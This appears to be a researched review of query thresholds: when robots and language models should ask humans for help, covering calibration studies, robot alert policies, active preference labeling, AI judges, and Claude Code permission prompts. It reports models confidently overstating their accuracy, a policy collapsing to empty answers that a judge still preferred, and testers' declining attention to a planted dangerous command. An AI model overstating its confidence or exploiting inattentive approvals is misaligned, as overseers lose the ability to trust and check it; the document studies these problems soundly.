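| 10 | never ask | 7.0 | 12.4 |

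When a question costs 8 or more, asking is never worthwhile, even for a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong. Under the simpler rule in the first section, unhelpful answers would count as errors, and the threshold would be 0.50 instead of 0.59 when a question costs 3.

### Measuring how often the robot is right

The formula needs a value for *p*, which is hard to measure in the field because nobody knows the true cause of most failures. Pathak and Krishna therefore caused the failures themselves in a simulator where a robot arm picks up objects. In grasp failures, the object slips because the grip is weak or the object is heavy or slippery. In detection failures, the robot can't find the object because it is hidden, missing or dimly lit, or because the robot doesn't recognize its name.

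Six open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, then diagnosed the failures from video frames. On grasp failures, none did better than always naming the most common cause, which is right 40% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, the two models studied most closely, had a measured accuracy of about 32%. At that accuracy, the break-even cost of a question is 8 − 8.5 × 0.32 = 5.3, so these models should always ask when a question costs 1 or 3 and never when it costs 6 or 10.

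This measurement used only 25 failures of each type. Eight right answers out of 25 are compatible with a true accuracy from 17% to 52%, which puts the break-even price between about 3.6 and 6.5. The advice therefore holds at prices of 1, 3 and 10 but could be wrong at 6.

### Four policies for asking

Pathak and Krishna compared four ways of deciding when to ask.

| Policy | When the robot asks |
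|---|---|
| Fixed | Always or never for each type of failure, depending on measured accuracy |
| Confidence | When the model's confidence in this diagnosis is below a threshold |
| Evidence | When a separate classifier finds that the images leave the cause unclear (grasp failures only) |
| Oracle | Exactly when the model's diagnosis is wrong |

No real robot could use the oracle policy, because it requires knowing the true cause, but it shows how much a robot would gain from always knowing whether its diagnosis is right. For a model that is right 32% of the time, when a question costs 3, the fixed policy is to always ask, at an average cost of 5.52. Under the oracle policy, the cost is 1 when the model is right and 6 when it is wrong, an average of 4.40, which is a fifth lower.

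The models' confidence captured almost none of this saving, except with Pixtral. Using each model's best measure of confidence, the confidence policy closed 0% of the gap between the fixed and oracle policies for Qwen, InternVL3 and Llama, 8% for Cosmos-Reason2, and 56% for Pixtral. Pixtral's best measure was the probability that the network assigned to its chosen answer, while the confidence it stated in words closed none of the gap. Asking when repeated runs gave different answers, a method similar to ensemble disagreement that takes less computation, didn't help either.

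On grasp failures, the evidence policy did no better than the confidence policy. The models in that comparison got nearly every case wrong, so no way of choosing among the cases could have helped. In a fairer test, the models received the robot's force measurements as ten lines of text. Four of the six diagnosed 46–54% of grasp failures correctly from the text alone, but their stated confidence still didn't predict their errors. Pixtral's confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong.

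The models' confidence scores look arbitrary. Qwen's score was 50 on every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2's was 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Qwen gave that answer on every grasp failure when it was listed last among the options, but on only 3–6% of them when it was listed first.

The models didn't ask sensibly even when told the penalty for each question. Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every stated penalty, and Llama asked on only 19–29% of failures even when the penalty was 1. At a penalty of 10, Qwen's constant questions left it about 5 or 6 units worse off per grasp failure than the fixed policy.

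### What else changes the value of an answer

A single answer raised the share of correct repairs to 70–81% for the models that asked, close to the simulated teacher's 80% reliability. However, the teacher's answers used nearly the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the answer only implied the cause, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy after asking fell from 77% to 48%.

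That drop is enough to reverse the decision to ask. If a question adds 3 to the penalty and a wrong repair adds 10, a question has to raise accuracy by 30 percentage points to be worth asking. Cosmos3-Nano got about 35% of diagnoses right without help, so clearly worded answers were worth asking for and indirect ones weren't. The accuracy of Cosmos-Reason2 and Llama dropped much less, so the value of an answer has to be measured for each model.

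The robot may also be able to read its force sensors, at a lower cost than asking a person. Classifiers trained on force data identified the cause of a grasp failure 99% of the time, compared with 55% at best for those trained on images. Adding the force data as text to the video raised Qwen's accuracy from 31% to 51%. Under the study's cost settings, that improvement saves 2 units, while the sensor reading costs 0.5. When a question costs 6 units or more, reading the sensors is the best choice for four of the six models.

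### Does stated confidence predict errors in larger models?

The six models have only 7 to 16 billion parameters, and some commercial models judge their own accuracy much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The score was the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing.

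A model that gets 80% of its answers right and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a query threshold can't use that confidence to select which answers to check. The progress in calibration reported in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) concerns only average confidence. Most models from June 2026 overestimated their accuracy at this task, by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, was off by only 0.1.

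Confident errors were still common in other studies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. If these models had asked for help whenever their confidence was below 80, they would have caught only 28% of their errors. The three coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) succeeded on 22–35% of their tasks but consistently predicted better results.

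Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers an explanation. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, numerical confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 51–68% of the time. The network's internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 62–80% of the time, which fits the exception Pathak and Krishna found in Pixtral. Many commercial models don't make those probabilities available.

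Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a language model for stating, at each step of a task, a probability close to the eventual outcome. After training, the model gave steps from successful attempts higher confidence than steps from failed ones 68–85% of the time, up from 46–58%. But in two of the three environments, the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success at least as well. When the model acted live, it mainly learned which tasks it would fail rather than which attempts at the same task were going wrong. Such confidence scores could help an agent hand over a hard task at the start, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt someone.

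### Pricing the answer instead of the uncertainty

Even a perfect confidence score would leave open whether the teacher can help, and some answers help more than others.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, studied a robot that has to find one particular object, such as a laptop, among several similar ones. They used human navigation instructions to estimate how much each kind of answer reduces uncertainty, and gave more informative answers a higher penalty. The penalty is 0.240 for a question about the route and 0.103 for checking whether a visible object is the right one. One route question reduces the score for a successful search from 1 to 0.79, and three reduce it to 0.49. These penalties measure how much help the robot received, not how much of the teacher's time it used. A yes-or-no check has a low penalty even if the teacher has to leave another job to answer it.

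How much a question burdens someone also depends on when they last had to answer one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that works out which dish a person is making. Its uncertainty threshold for asking is high just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. If the threshold fell from 90% to 30% of the maximum possible uncertainty over six steps, a robot whose uncertainty stayed at 60% would wait until the fourth step to ask again. In simulated cooking, the robot asked about two questions per meal, and its average number of mistakes fell from 4.90 to 4.10.

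Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, went further and predicted the workload for different groups of users. Their robot feeds people who can't feed themselves, and asks how to pick up a piece of food only if the possible gain exceeds the predicted burden of asking. In a study with 19 people, it succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked.

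However, when a robot adapts to its users, a small difference in reported workload can lead to much worse service for the people who most need the robot. In surveys, people with mobility limitations reported a slightly higher workload from questions than other people did, 0.40 compared with 0.36. When the simulated robot used predictions fitted to the first group, it asked less often and its average task score was 0.34, compared with 0.67 when it used predictions for the other group. Designers who let a system learn how much its questions burden users should check what each group loses when the robot stops asking.

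### Learning from logged missions

Jiang and colleagues' robot explores tunnels and other difficult places, and sometimes gets stuck or keeps covering the same ground. It can send an alert to ask the teacher to place a waypoint on the map for it to drive to. The robot learned when to send alerts by training on 134 simulated missions, cut into more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps. More examples of human help came from a model fitted to the behaviour of 27 people.

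The network takes in the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, a map of nearby obstacles and the history of alerts. One of its three outputs predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and another predicts how much it will make after human help. The third estimates the long-term value of sending an alert and of staying silent, and the robot picks the option with the higher estimate. The robot doesn't use the two progress predictions directly in this choice, but learning to make them improves the part of the network that all three outputs share.

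The robot might have freed itself after an alert without the teacher's help, so the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without help. With help, the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more.

The main comparison was with two fixed rules, under which the robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The researchers tuned these numbers by searching over values on separate missions. They also tested a rule that set thresholds on the two learned predictions, sending an alert when the robot's expected progress without help was below 0.2 and the expected benefit from help was above 0.2. A fourth method adapted the algorithm behind the feeding robot. The simulated teachers imitated either experts or novices.

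| Teacher | Rule for alerts | Area explored (m²) | Time to recover (s) | Area per alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fixed rules | 199.0 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| Expert | Thresholds on learned predictions | 218.6 | 43.8 | 14.6 |
| Expert | Adapted feeding algorithm | 224.3 | 38.7 | 16.8 |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232.0 | 29.1 | 21.1 |
| Novice | Fixed rules | 189.7 | 100.6 | 4.7 |
| Novice | Thresholds on learned predictions | 205.4 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
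| Novice | Adapted feeding algorithm | 205.8 | 56.7 | 13.2 |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217.0 | 41.2 | 16.7 |

Dividing the area per mission by the area per alert suggests that the fixed rules sent about 24 alerts per mission to experts and 40 to novices, while the learned policy sent about 11 and 13. Novices probably received more alerts under the fixed rules because a poor waypoint leaves the robot stuck, which sets off the alarm again. A fixed rule can therefore send the most alerts when the teacher is least able to help.

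The results give less support to the idea that predicting the teacher's helpfulness is the key factor. With novices, a version trained to predict only the robot's progress explored 215.9 square metres, almost as much as the full policy. Predicting helpfulness did increase the area explored in the ten seconds after an alert, from 8.1 to 12.0 square metres.

### Twenty people supervising a robot

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors while checking the labels on objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order.

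| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Both kinds of alert reduced workload, because participants no longer had to watch the robot constantly. The fixed rules achieved almost two thirds of the total reduction, but only a quarter of the increase in explored area. The learned policy's main advantage was better timing. It sent roughly four unsuccessful alerts per session, compared with nine for the fixed rules. The differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance, and participants rated both kinds of alert about equally useful.

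The participants did not try the thresholds on learned predictions, so the study can't show whether a real team needs the full policy. Both alert systems also came from simulation. Tuning the 12-second limit on the outdoor course might have narrowed the gap.

### AIM: learning from the teacher's corrections

Jiang and colleagues' robot needs records of what happened after people helped. AIM, introduced in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead learns when to ask from the same demonstrations that train the robot to act. The teacher watches the first two runs and intervenes as needed. These corrections train a score that is high where the learner would act differently from the teacher, and AIM uses this score to decide when to ask.

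High scores also spread back to the situations that led up to a disagreement, so the learner can ask before it gets into trouble. Without this step, the simulated car's success rate fell from 82% to 57%. The scores fall as the learner comes to match the teacher. On a short test road, the car stopped asking at the roadblock after 3,000 training steps and altogether by 4,000, while ThriftyDAgger was still asking near the obstacles.

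Cai, Peng and Zhou report that their method, AIM, improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in the teacher's effort and learning efficiency. In the maze, AIM used about 400 steps of teaching and ThriftyDAgger about 2,000, but in the main driving test both used about 2,000.

AIM's score measures whether the teacher would act differently from the robot, which is closer to the value of an answer than ensemble variance is. It doesn't measure whether the difference matters, and it assumes the teacher is right. If the teacher makes mistakes, AIM would learn to ask wherever the robot failed to copy those mistakes.

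### Learned policies and plain thresholds

A learned policy can use information that a threshold leaves out, such as the shape of the passage ahead or the result of the last three alerts. Language models can also learn to ask better questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming tasks and let AI agents ask a simulated person for them. On database tasks, four commercial models solved 86–91% with full information but only 5–39% when they had to ask. Rewarding a smaller model for relevant questions improved its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to another kind of programming task.

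A plain threshold needs much less data than a learned policy. Pathak and Krishna's fixed policy needs a few cost values, the reliability of the teacher's answers and 25 staged failures of each type. These measurements go out of date when the robot or its surroundings change, and someone then has to repeat them. A learned policy can also go out of date, but retraining it takes more than 25 new cases.

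A formula also makes it easier to change how much weight a query carries. If the teacher takes on a second robot and each question counts twice as much, the threshold at a weight of 3 moves from 0.59 to 0.24 at once. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the weight depends on the training rewards. An alert that leads to help and any new progress earns between 6 and 11 points, an ordinary step of progress earns 1, and an unnecessary alert loses 1. None of these numbers represents the teacher's time, and changing them requires retraining the policy.

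Predictability may matter to the teacher as well. Participants in the Spot study decided whether to step in by watching for a robot that had stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already been. They trusted fixed alerts slightly more, although the difference was not significant, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because the alerts matched their expectations. After an accident, an investigator can quickly check a 12-second rule against the log. For the learned policy, the researchers had to plot thousands of decisions to see that alerts were most common when predicted progress was low and predicted benefit was high.

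Simple thresholds on learned predictions are a good compromise. In simulation, the learned policy explored more area than the fixed rules did, and the thresholds achieved a little under 60% of that gain with both experts and novices. A supervisor can read the two predictions behind each alert and adjust either threshold without retraining.

An organization without records can start with a simple threshold and save the outcome of every query as training data. But if the robot asks only after 12 seconds without moving, the records contain no earlier requests, so the organization can't tell from them whether asking after five seconds would have been better. Some queries at random moments, like those in ASkDAgger, would provide the missing data with little extra work for the teacher.

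## Preference labels for language models: asking only about uncertain comparisons

Language models can also learn from selective queries, though the question for the teacher is usually which of two answers is better. Developers can use these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

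1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is 1.5 higher has an 82% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the language model then learns to write answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward network. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the language model has become to write it since preference training began, so the recorded choices train the language model directly.

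The human choices are the expensive part of a preference dataset. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that each expert comparison takes 5–10 minutes and costs $10–30. At those prices, 62,000 comparisons would cost between $620,000 and $1.9 million.

Queries about preference labels serve only to train the model, whereas a robot that fails to ask may break something immediately. If the threshold rules out a query, the developer can drop the comparison, which may lose useful training data, or train on the model's own guess, which may teach it something false.

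### Unfamiliar pairs and disputed pairs

Epistemic uncertainty about a comparison means that the model has few labelled pairs like it. For example, a reward model trained on cooking advice may be unable to predict which of two mathematical proofs is better. Aleatoric uncertainty means that people disagree, as they might about whether a brisk answer is better than a chatty one. The model may give each option a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases, but only a label on the proofs is likely to improve it much.

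*RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual way to separate the two, which is to treat people's choices as random but the rewards behind them as fixed, so that all uncertainty about the rewards is epistemic. If thousands of people have split evenly over similar pairs, the model can estimate with high confidence that the two rewards are equal and still be unable to predict the next person's choice. Developers can also measure disagreement directly by having several people label each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on such datasets, using the split among annotators instead of a single winner.

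### A threshold on what the labels already cover

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, designed an algorithm called APPO that asks only about unfamiliar pairs. It describes each answer by *d* numbers, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. It picks one answer at random for comparison.
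2. It estimates how much better each possible answer is than that one, adds an *uncertainty bonus*, and picks the answer with the highest total.
3. If the pair's uncertainty is at or below the threshold, it uses the chosen answer without asking anyone and learns nothing from the round.
4. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, it draws a new first answer from its current policy, asks a person to compare the pair, and updates its estimates.

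The bonus makes the learner try answers it has little data on. If one answer has an estimated lead of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.1, and another has a lead of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.3, the learner picks the second because its total is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the first.

The uncertainty score is

√(*x*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*),

where *x* is the difference between the two answers' features. The matrix Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by *xx*ᵀ with each labelled pair. The score is high when two answers differ in ways that the labelled pairs rarely did. It depends on which pairs people have compared, but not on what they chose, so people's disagreement about a pair doesn't keep the score high.

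Suppose answers have only one feature, they always differ by 1, and Σ starts at 1. After *n* labels, Σ is 1 + *n* and the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + *n*). With a threshold of 0.1, the system stops asking after 99 labels, because 1/√100 = 0.1. Halving the threshold to 0.05 raises the number of labels to 399, which roughly quadruples the teacher's work.

A learner might instead have two features, one measuring length and the other politeness. After 99 labels on pairs that differ only in length, a pair that differs only in politeness still has an uncertainty of 1. At a threshold of 0.1, the learner needs another 99 labels for politeness, or 198 in total.

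### What the bounds promise

Ji and colleagues prove limits on both the number of queries and the *regret*, which is the total reward lost by using answers that were not the best. Let Δ be the smallest gap in reward between a best answer and a worse one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they set the threshold in proportion to Δ/√*d* and show that, with high probability,

- regret is at most of order *d*²/Δ
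- the number of queries is at most of order *d*²/Δ².

Neither limit grows with the number of prompts, so the learner eventually stops asking. With a threshold of zero, it would ask about every prompt. As in the length and politeness example, the limit on queries is roughly the number of features divided by the square of the threshold. With a threshold of Δ/√*d*, the limit is roughly *d* ÷ (Δ²/*d*) = *d*²/Δ².

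Rounds without queries add no regret, because the threshold keeps the learner's error smaller than Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the threshold ensures that the chosen answer's total is at most 0.15 too high. The best answer's total is never too low. A worse answer is truly at least 0.2 below the best one, so overestimating it by 0.15 can't raise its total above the best answer's.

To set the threshold this way, the user has to know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if it is unknown, but each trial may need new labels. The limit on queries also becomes very large when two answers are nearly equally good. If Δ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the limit rises a hundredfold, even though confusing two such answers does very little harm. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that existing guarantees for exploration can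 depend exponentially on some properties of the model, and proves a polynomial bound for its own scheme.

### The version for real language models

Language models' rewards aren't weighted sums of a few known features, so Ji and colleagues built a practical version called ADPO that uses a simpler score, the predicted gap between the two answers' rewards. If the gap is below the threshold, ADPO asks a person to compare the two answers; otherwise, the model trains on its own guess. (One formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the explanation and the results fit only this reading.) With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO asks unless the model gives one answer at least an 82% probability of being preferred.

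This is an ordinary confidence threshold, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover it. Unlike APPO's score, it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. When people disagree about a pair, the model's prediction can stay near 50% however many labels it has, and when a pair is unfamiliar, the model can predict a large gap that is wrong.

They tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 62,000 pairs that already had labels and revealing a label only when the model requested it. They call these human labels, but the pairs come from the training of a model called Zephyr, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, list among the models trained on comparisons scored by an AI judge. The table shows the average over six benchmarks and the results for two of them: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K,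 a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 | 47.56 | 24.41 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
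| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
| Confident pairs skipped, threshold 1.0 | 40,000 | 58.44 | 41.62 | 28.73 |

With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO used about half as many labels as complete DPO and had a slightly higher average. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 30,000 fewer labels would save $300,000 to $900,000.

Most of that saving was available without any threshold. Ordinary DPO had made 96% of its improvement after 35,700 labels, so a developer could have stopped labeling there. ADPO's 0.41-point lead over DPO at that point comes from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO was 0.34 points behind on average. None of the six benchmarks measures whether people prefer the model's answers.

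The last row of the table suggests that choosing uncertain pairs didn't help by itself. When the model skipped pairs it was confident about instead of guessing their labels, it used more labels than the early version of DPO and scored slightly lower. Thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2 gave similar results. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from also training on its own guesses.

### What a wrong guess does to later training

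Training a model on its own guesses makes it more confident in them. At a threshold of 1.0, the model trained on its guesses required 16,000 labels, while the one that skipped the guessed pairs required 40,000. Each guess probably widened the predicted gap for that pair and similar ones, so fewer later pairs fell below the threshold.

Training on the model's own guess is harmless if the guess is right. Suppose the model favours the wrong answer by 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 83%. In DPO, a label pushes the gap with a force proportional to one minus the probability of the labelled answer. The model's own label therefore widens the gap with a force of 0.17, whereas a correct human label would push it back with a force of 0.83, about five times as hard. But 1.6 is above the threshold of 1.5, so the system doesn't ask a person, and each further guess moves the gap further above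 the threshold.

At the lowest threshold, the model guessed the labels for 74% of the pairs, and its mathematics score fell well below its starting score. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain ADPO's weaker results on some benchmarks. Wrong guesses could also be responsible, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) measures the damage from wrong labels by reversing some at random. In one test, a model trained with DPO won 85.4% of comparisons with its starting version when no labels were reversed, 80.4% when 20% were, and 69.8% when 40% were. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels, won 88.2% with 20% reversed and 81.6% with 40%. A model's own errors may do more harm than random ones, because they tend to occur on the same kinds of pair and so don't cancel out.

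One precaution is to wait until the model has learned from reliable labels before using its own. Lee and colleagues' method starts with human comparisons alone and gradually gives more weight to answers the model has labelled itself. It uses the human comparisons to set a reward threshold, then labels answers above it as good and those below it as bad. It does not send answers close to the threshold to a person. A model trained this way with 1% of the comparisons in a standard dataset did better than models trained by rival methods with 10%.

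*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each existing label is to be wrong and corrects it accordingly, but makes very few corrections in the first fifth of training. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average score from 71.0 to 73.6.

### Uncertain pairs compared with random pairs

A fair test of a selection method compares it with random choice using the same number of labels. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models answer each prompt, then compared ways of choosing two answers for an AI judge to label. The table shows the improvement over the starting model.

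| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random. For the reward model, the difference was 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. The best method for the reward model also uses uncertainty, but to find pairs in which one answer could be far better than the other. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 labels for pairs chosen this way worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 labels for random pairs.

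Melikidze and colleagues argue that a pair with a large difference in quality gives a clearer training signal than a pair with a small one. This may also explain ADPO's results. The version that skipped confident pairs lost the clearest contrasts, while full ADPO kept them and usually labeled them without asking a human.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection when models trained on their own latest answers. The active method picked the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. Random selection usually did about as well or better. For example, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, a small Qwen model trained to avoid harmful answers beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after active selection. The paper suggests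 that selection adds little because a model's own answers are already such good training material. It tested only this one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Active selection also took 20 times as long, 181 seconds per training cycle instead of 9. The extra time is less than an expert needs for one comparison, so it matters mainly when the labels come from a cheap AI judge. The clearest benefit was stability. With a small Gemma model and a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered general ability by an average of 9.6 percentage points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Active selection also had a higher average win rate, 76% compared with 55%, but the rate varied widely between runs.

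*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for choosing comparisons by uncertainty. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which answer in each pair a person would choose. The teacher labels the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The predictions vary most for "positive" and "Neutral." and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would be a needless query.

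With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a standard one trained on 200,000. A reward model trained on real human choices supplied the labels in place of people. Only part of the tenfold reduction may come from selecting which comparisons to label, because the system also updated the model after every batch of labels and used a small adjustment that stopped performance from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues expect the reduction to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but they are extrapolating from experiments with at most 200,000 prompts.

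The benefit also depends on how the learner measures uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection beat random selection when uncertainty was estimated with an ensemble, but not when it was estimated with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network. The paper's own method only matched random selection.

How well a selection method works can also change as learning progresses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares methods on a dataset of conversations. Asking about the pairs with the least certain outcome, as ADPO does, worked poorly at first but caught up later. Spreading labels across the features, much as APPO's score does, worked well early on and then stalled. A method that combined the two did best throughout. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*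 (2025) likewise finds that aleatoric and epistemic scores complement each other when a model learns to check individual steps of reasoning.

### People for the doubtful pairs, an AI judge for the rest

Developers can give the confident pairs to a stronger AI model instead of leaving them to the model in training. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o had chosen than the one it had rejected.

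Suppose the cutoff is a score difference of 2 in either direction. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice at least 2 higher than the other answer, the system keeps GPT-4o's label. If the other answer scores at least 2 higher, the system reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. The system sets the cutoffs at bends in the curve of ranked scores, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It then retrains the reward model on the more reliable labels and repeats the process.

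The next table shows how often the final language models beat their starting version. In the two middle rows, people labelled 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries.

| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

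Sending people the uncertain pairs was clearly better than sending them random ones, at least for conversations. However, the researchers created the "human" labels used as reference answers by having a model reverse 20–25% of the original human labels. This probably made the labels more consistent than real people's, and so easier for the reward model to learn from a few examples.

Wrong labels from an AI judge can also stay in the training set and limit the effect of a few human corrections. The full system drops doubtful AI labels and counts each human label several times. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised the reward model's accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With them, it reached 87.7%.

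Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a threshold to divide comparisons between two AI systems. A fast reward model handles most pairs, and those with uncertainty scores above the threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The score measures epistemic uncertainty and, like APPO's, rises when a pair is unlike the labelled ones. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because a better judge may not help much when people disagree.

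| Threshold | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time, and the judge alone 88.1%. Lowering the threshold from 1.40 to 1.30 quadrupled the judge's workload, so a user would need to tune the threshold carefully. Language models trained with this system improved less clearly. With about 18% of pairs going to the judge, their win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 29.8% when those pairs were the uncertain ones and 28.5% when they were chosen at random.

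Uncertainty works better here than in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment because here it is used only to identify the pairs the cheap labeller is likely to get wrong, rather than the pairs that would teach a language model the most. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest going further and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

The choice of uncertainty measure also matters when a cheap AI judge passes some prompts on to a better source of labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests ways to choose those prompts. Choosing prompts where the judge gave the answers close scores captured only 5% of the possible gain, because close scores can also mean that the prompt is difficult. Asking the judge for a confidence interval around each score, and choosing prompts with wide intervals, captured 26%.

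Thresholds of this kind miss errors that the judge makes with high confidence. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a reward model served as the judge while a small Gemma model trained on its verdicts. The Gemma model's answers kept getting shorter, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge still preferred these empty answers to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. People who saw only the judge's uncertain comparisons could have missed this, but a few randomly chosen comparisons would have revealed it.

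## Coding agents and hospital alarms: how the number of alerts affects attention

Rules for setting a query threshold require an estimate of how often the teacher is right, and most treat that rate as fixed. In practice, it can depend on how many queries the teacher has already answered. Researchers have studied this for decades using alarms in laboratories and hospitals, and usage data are now also available from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer.

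### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

If 97% of commands were safe, a careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

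Real developers may do better, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, so the result is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, the tendency for people to miss a target more often when it rarely appears. But the experiment did not vary how common dangerous commands were, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of tiredness and habit.

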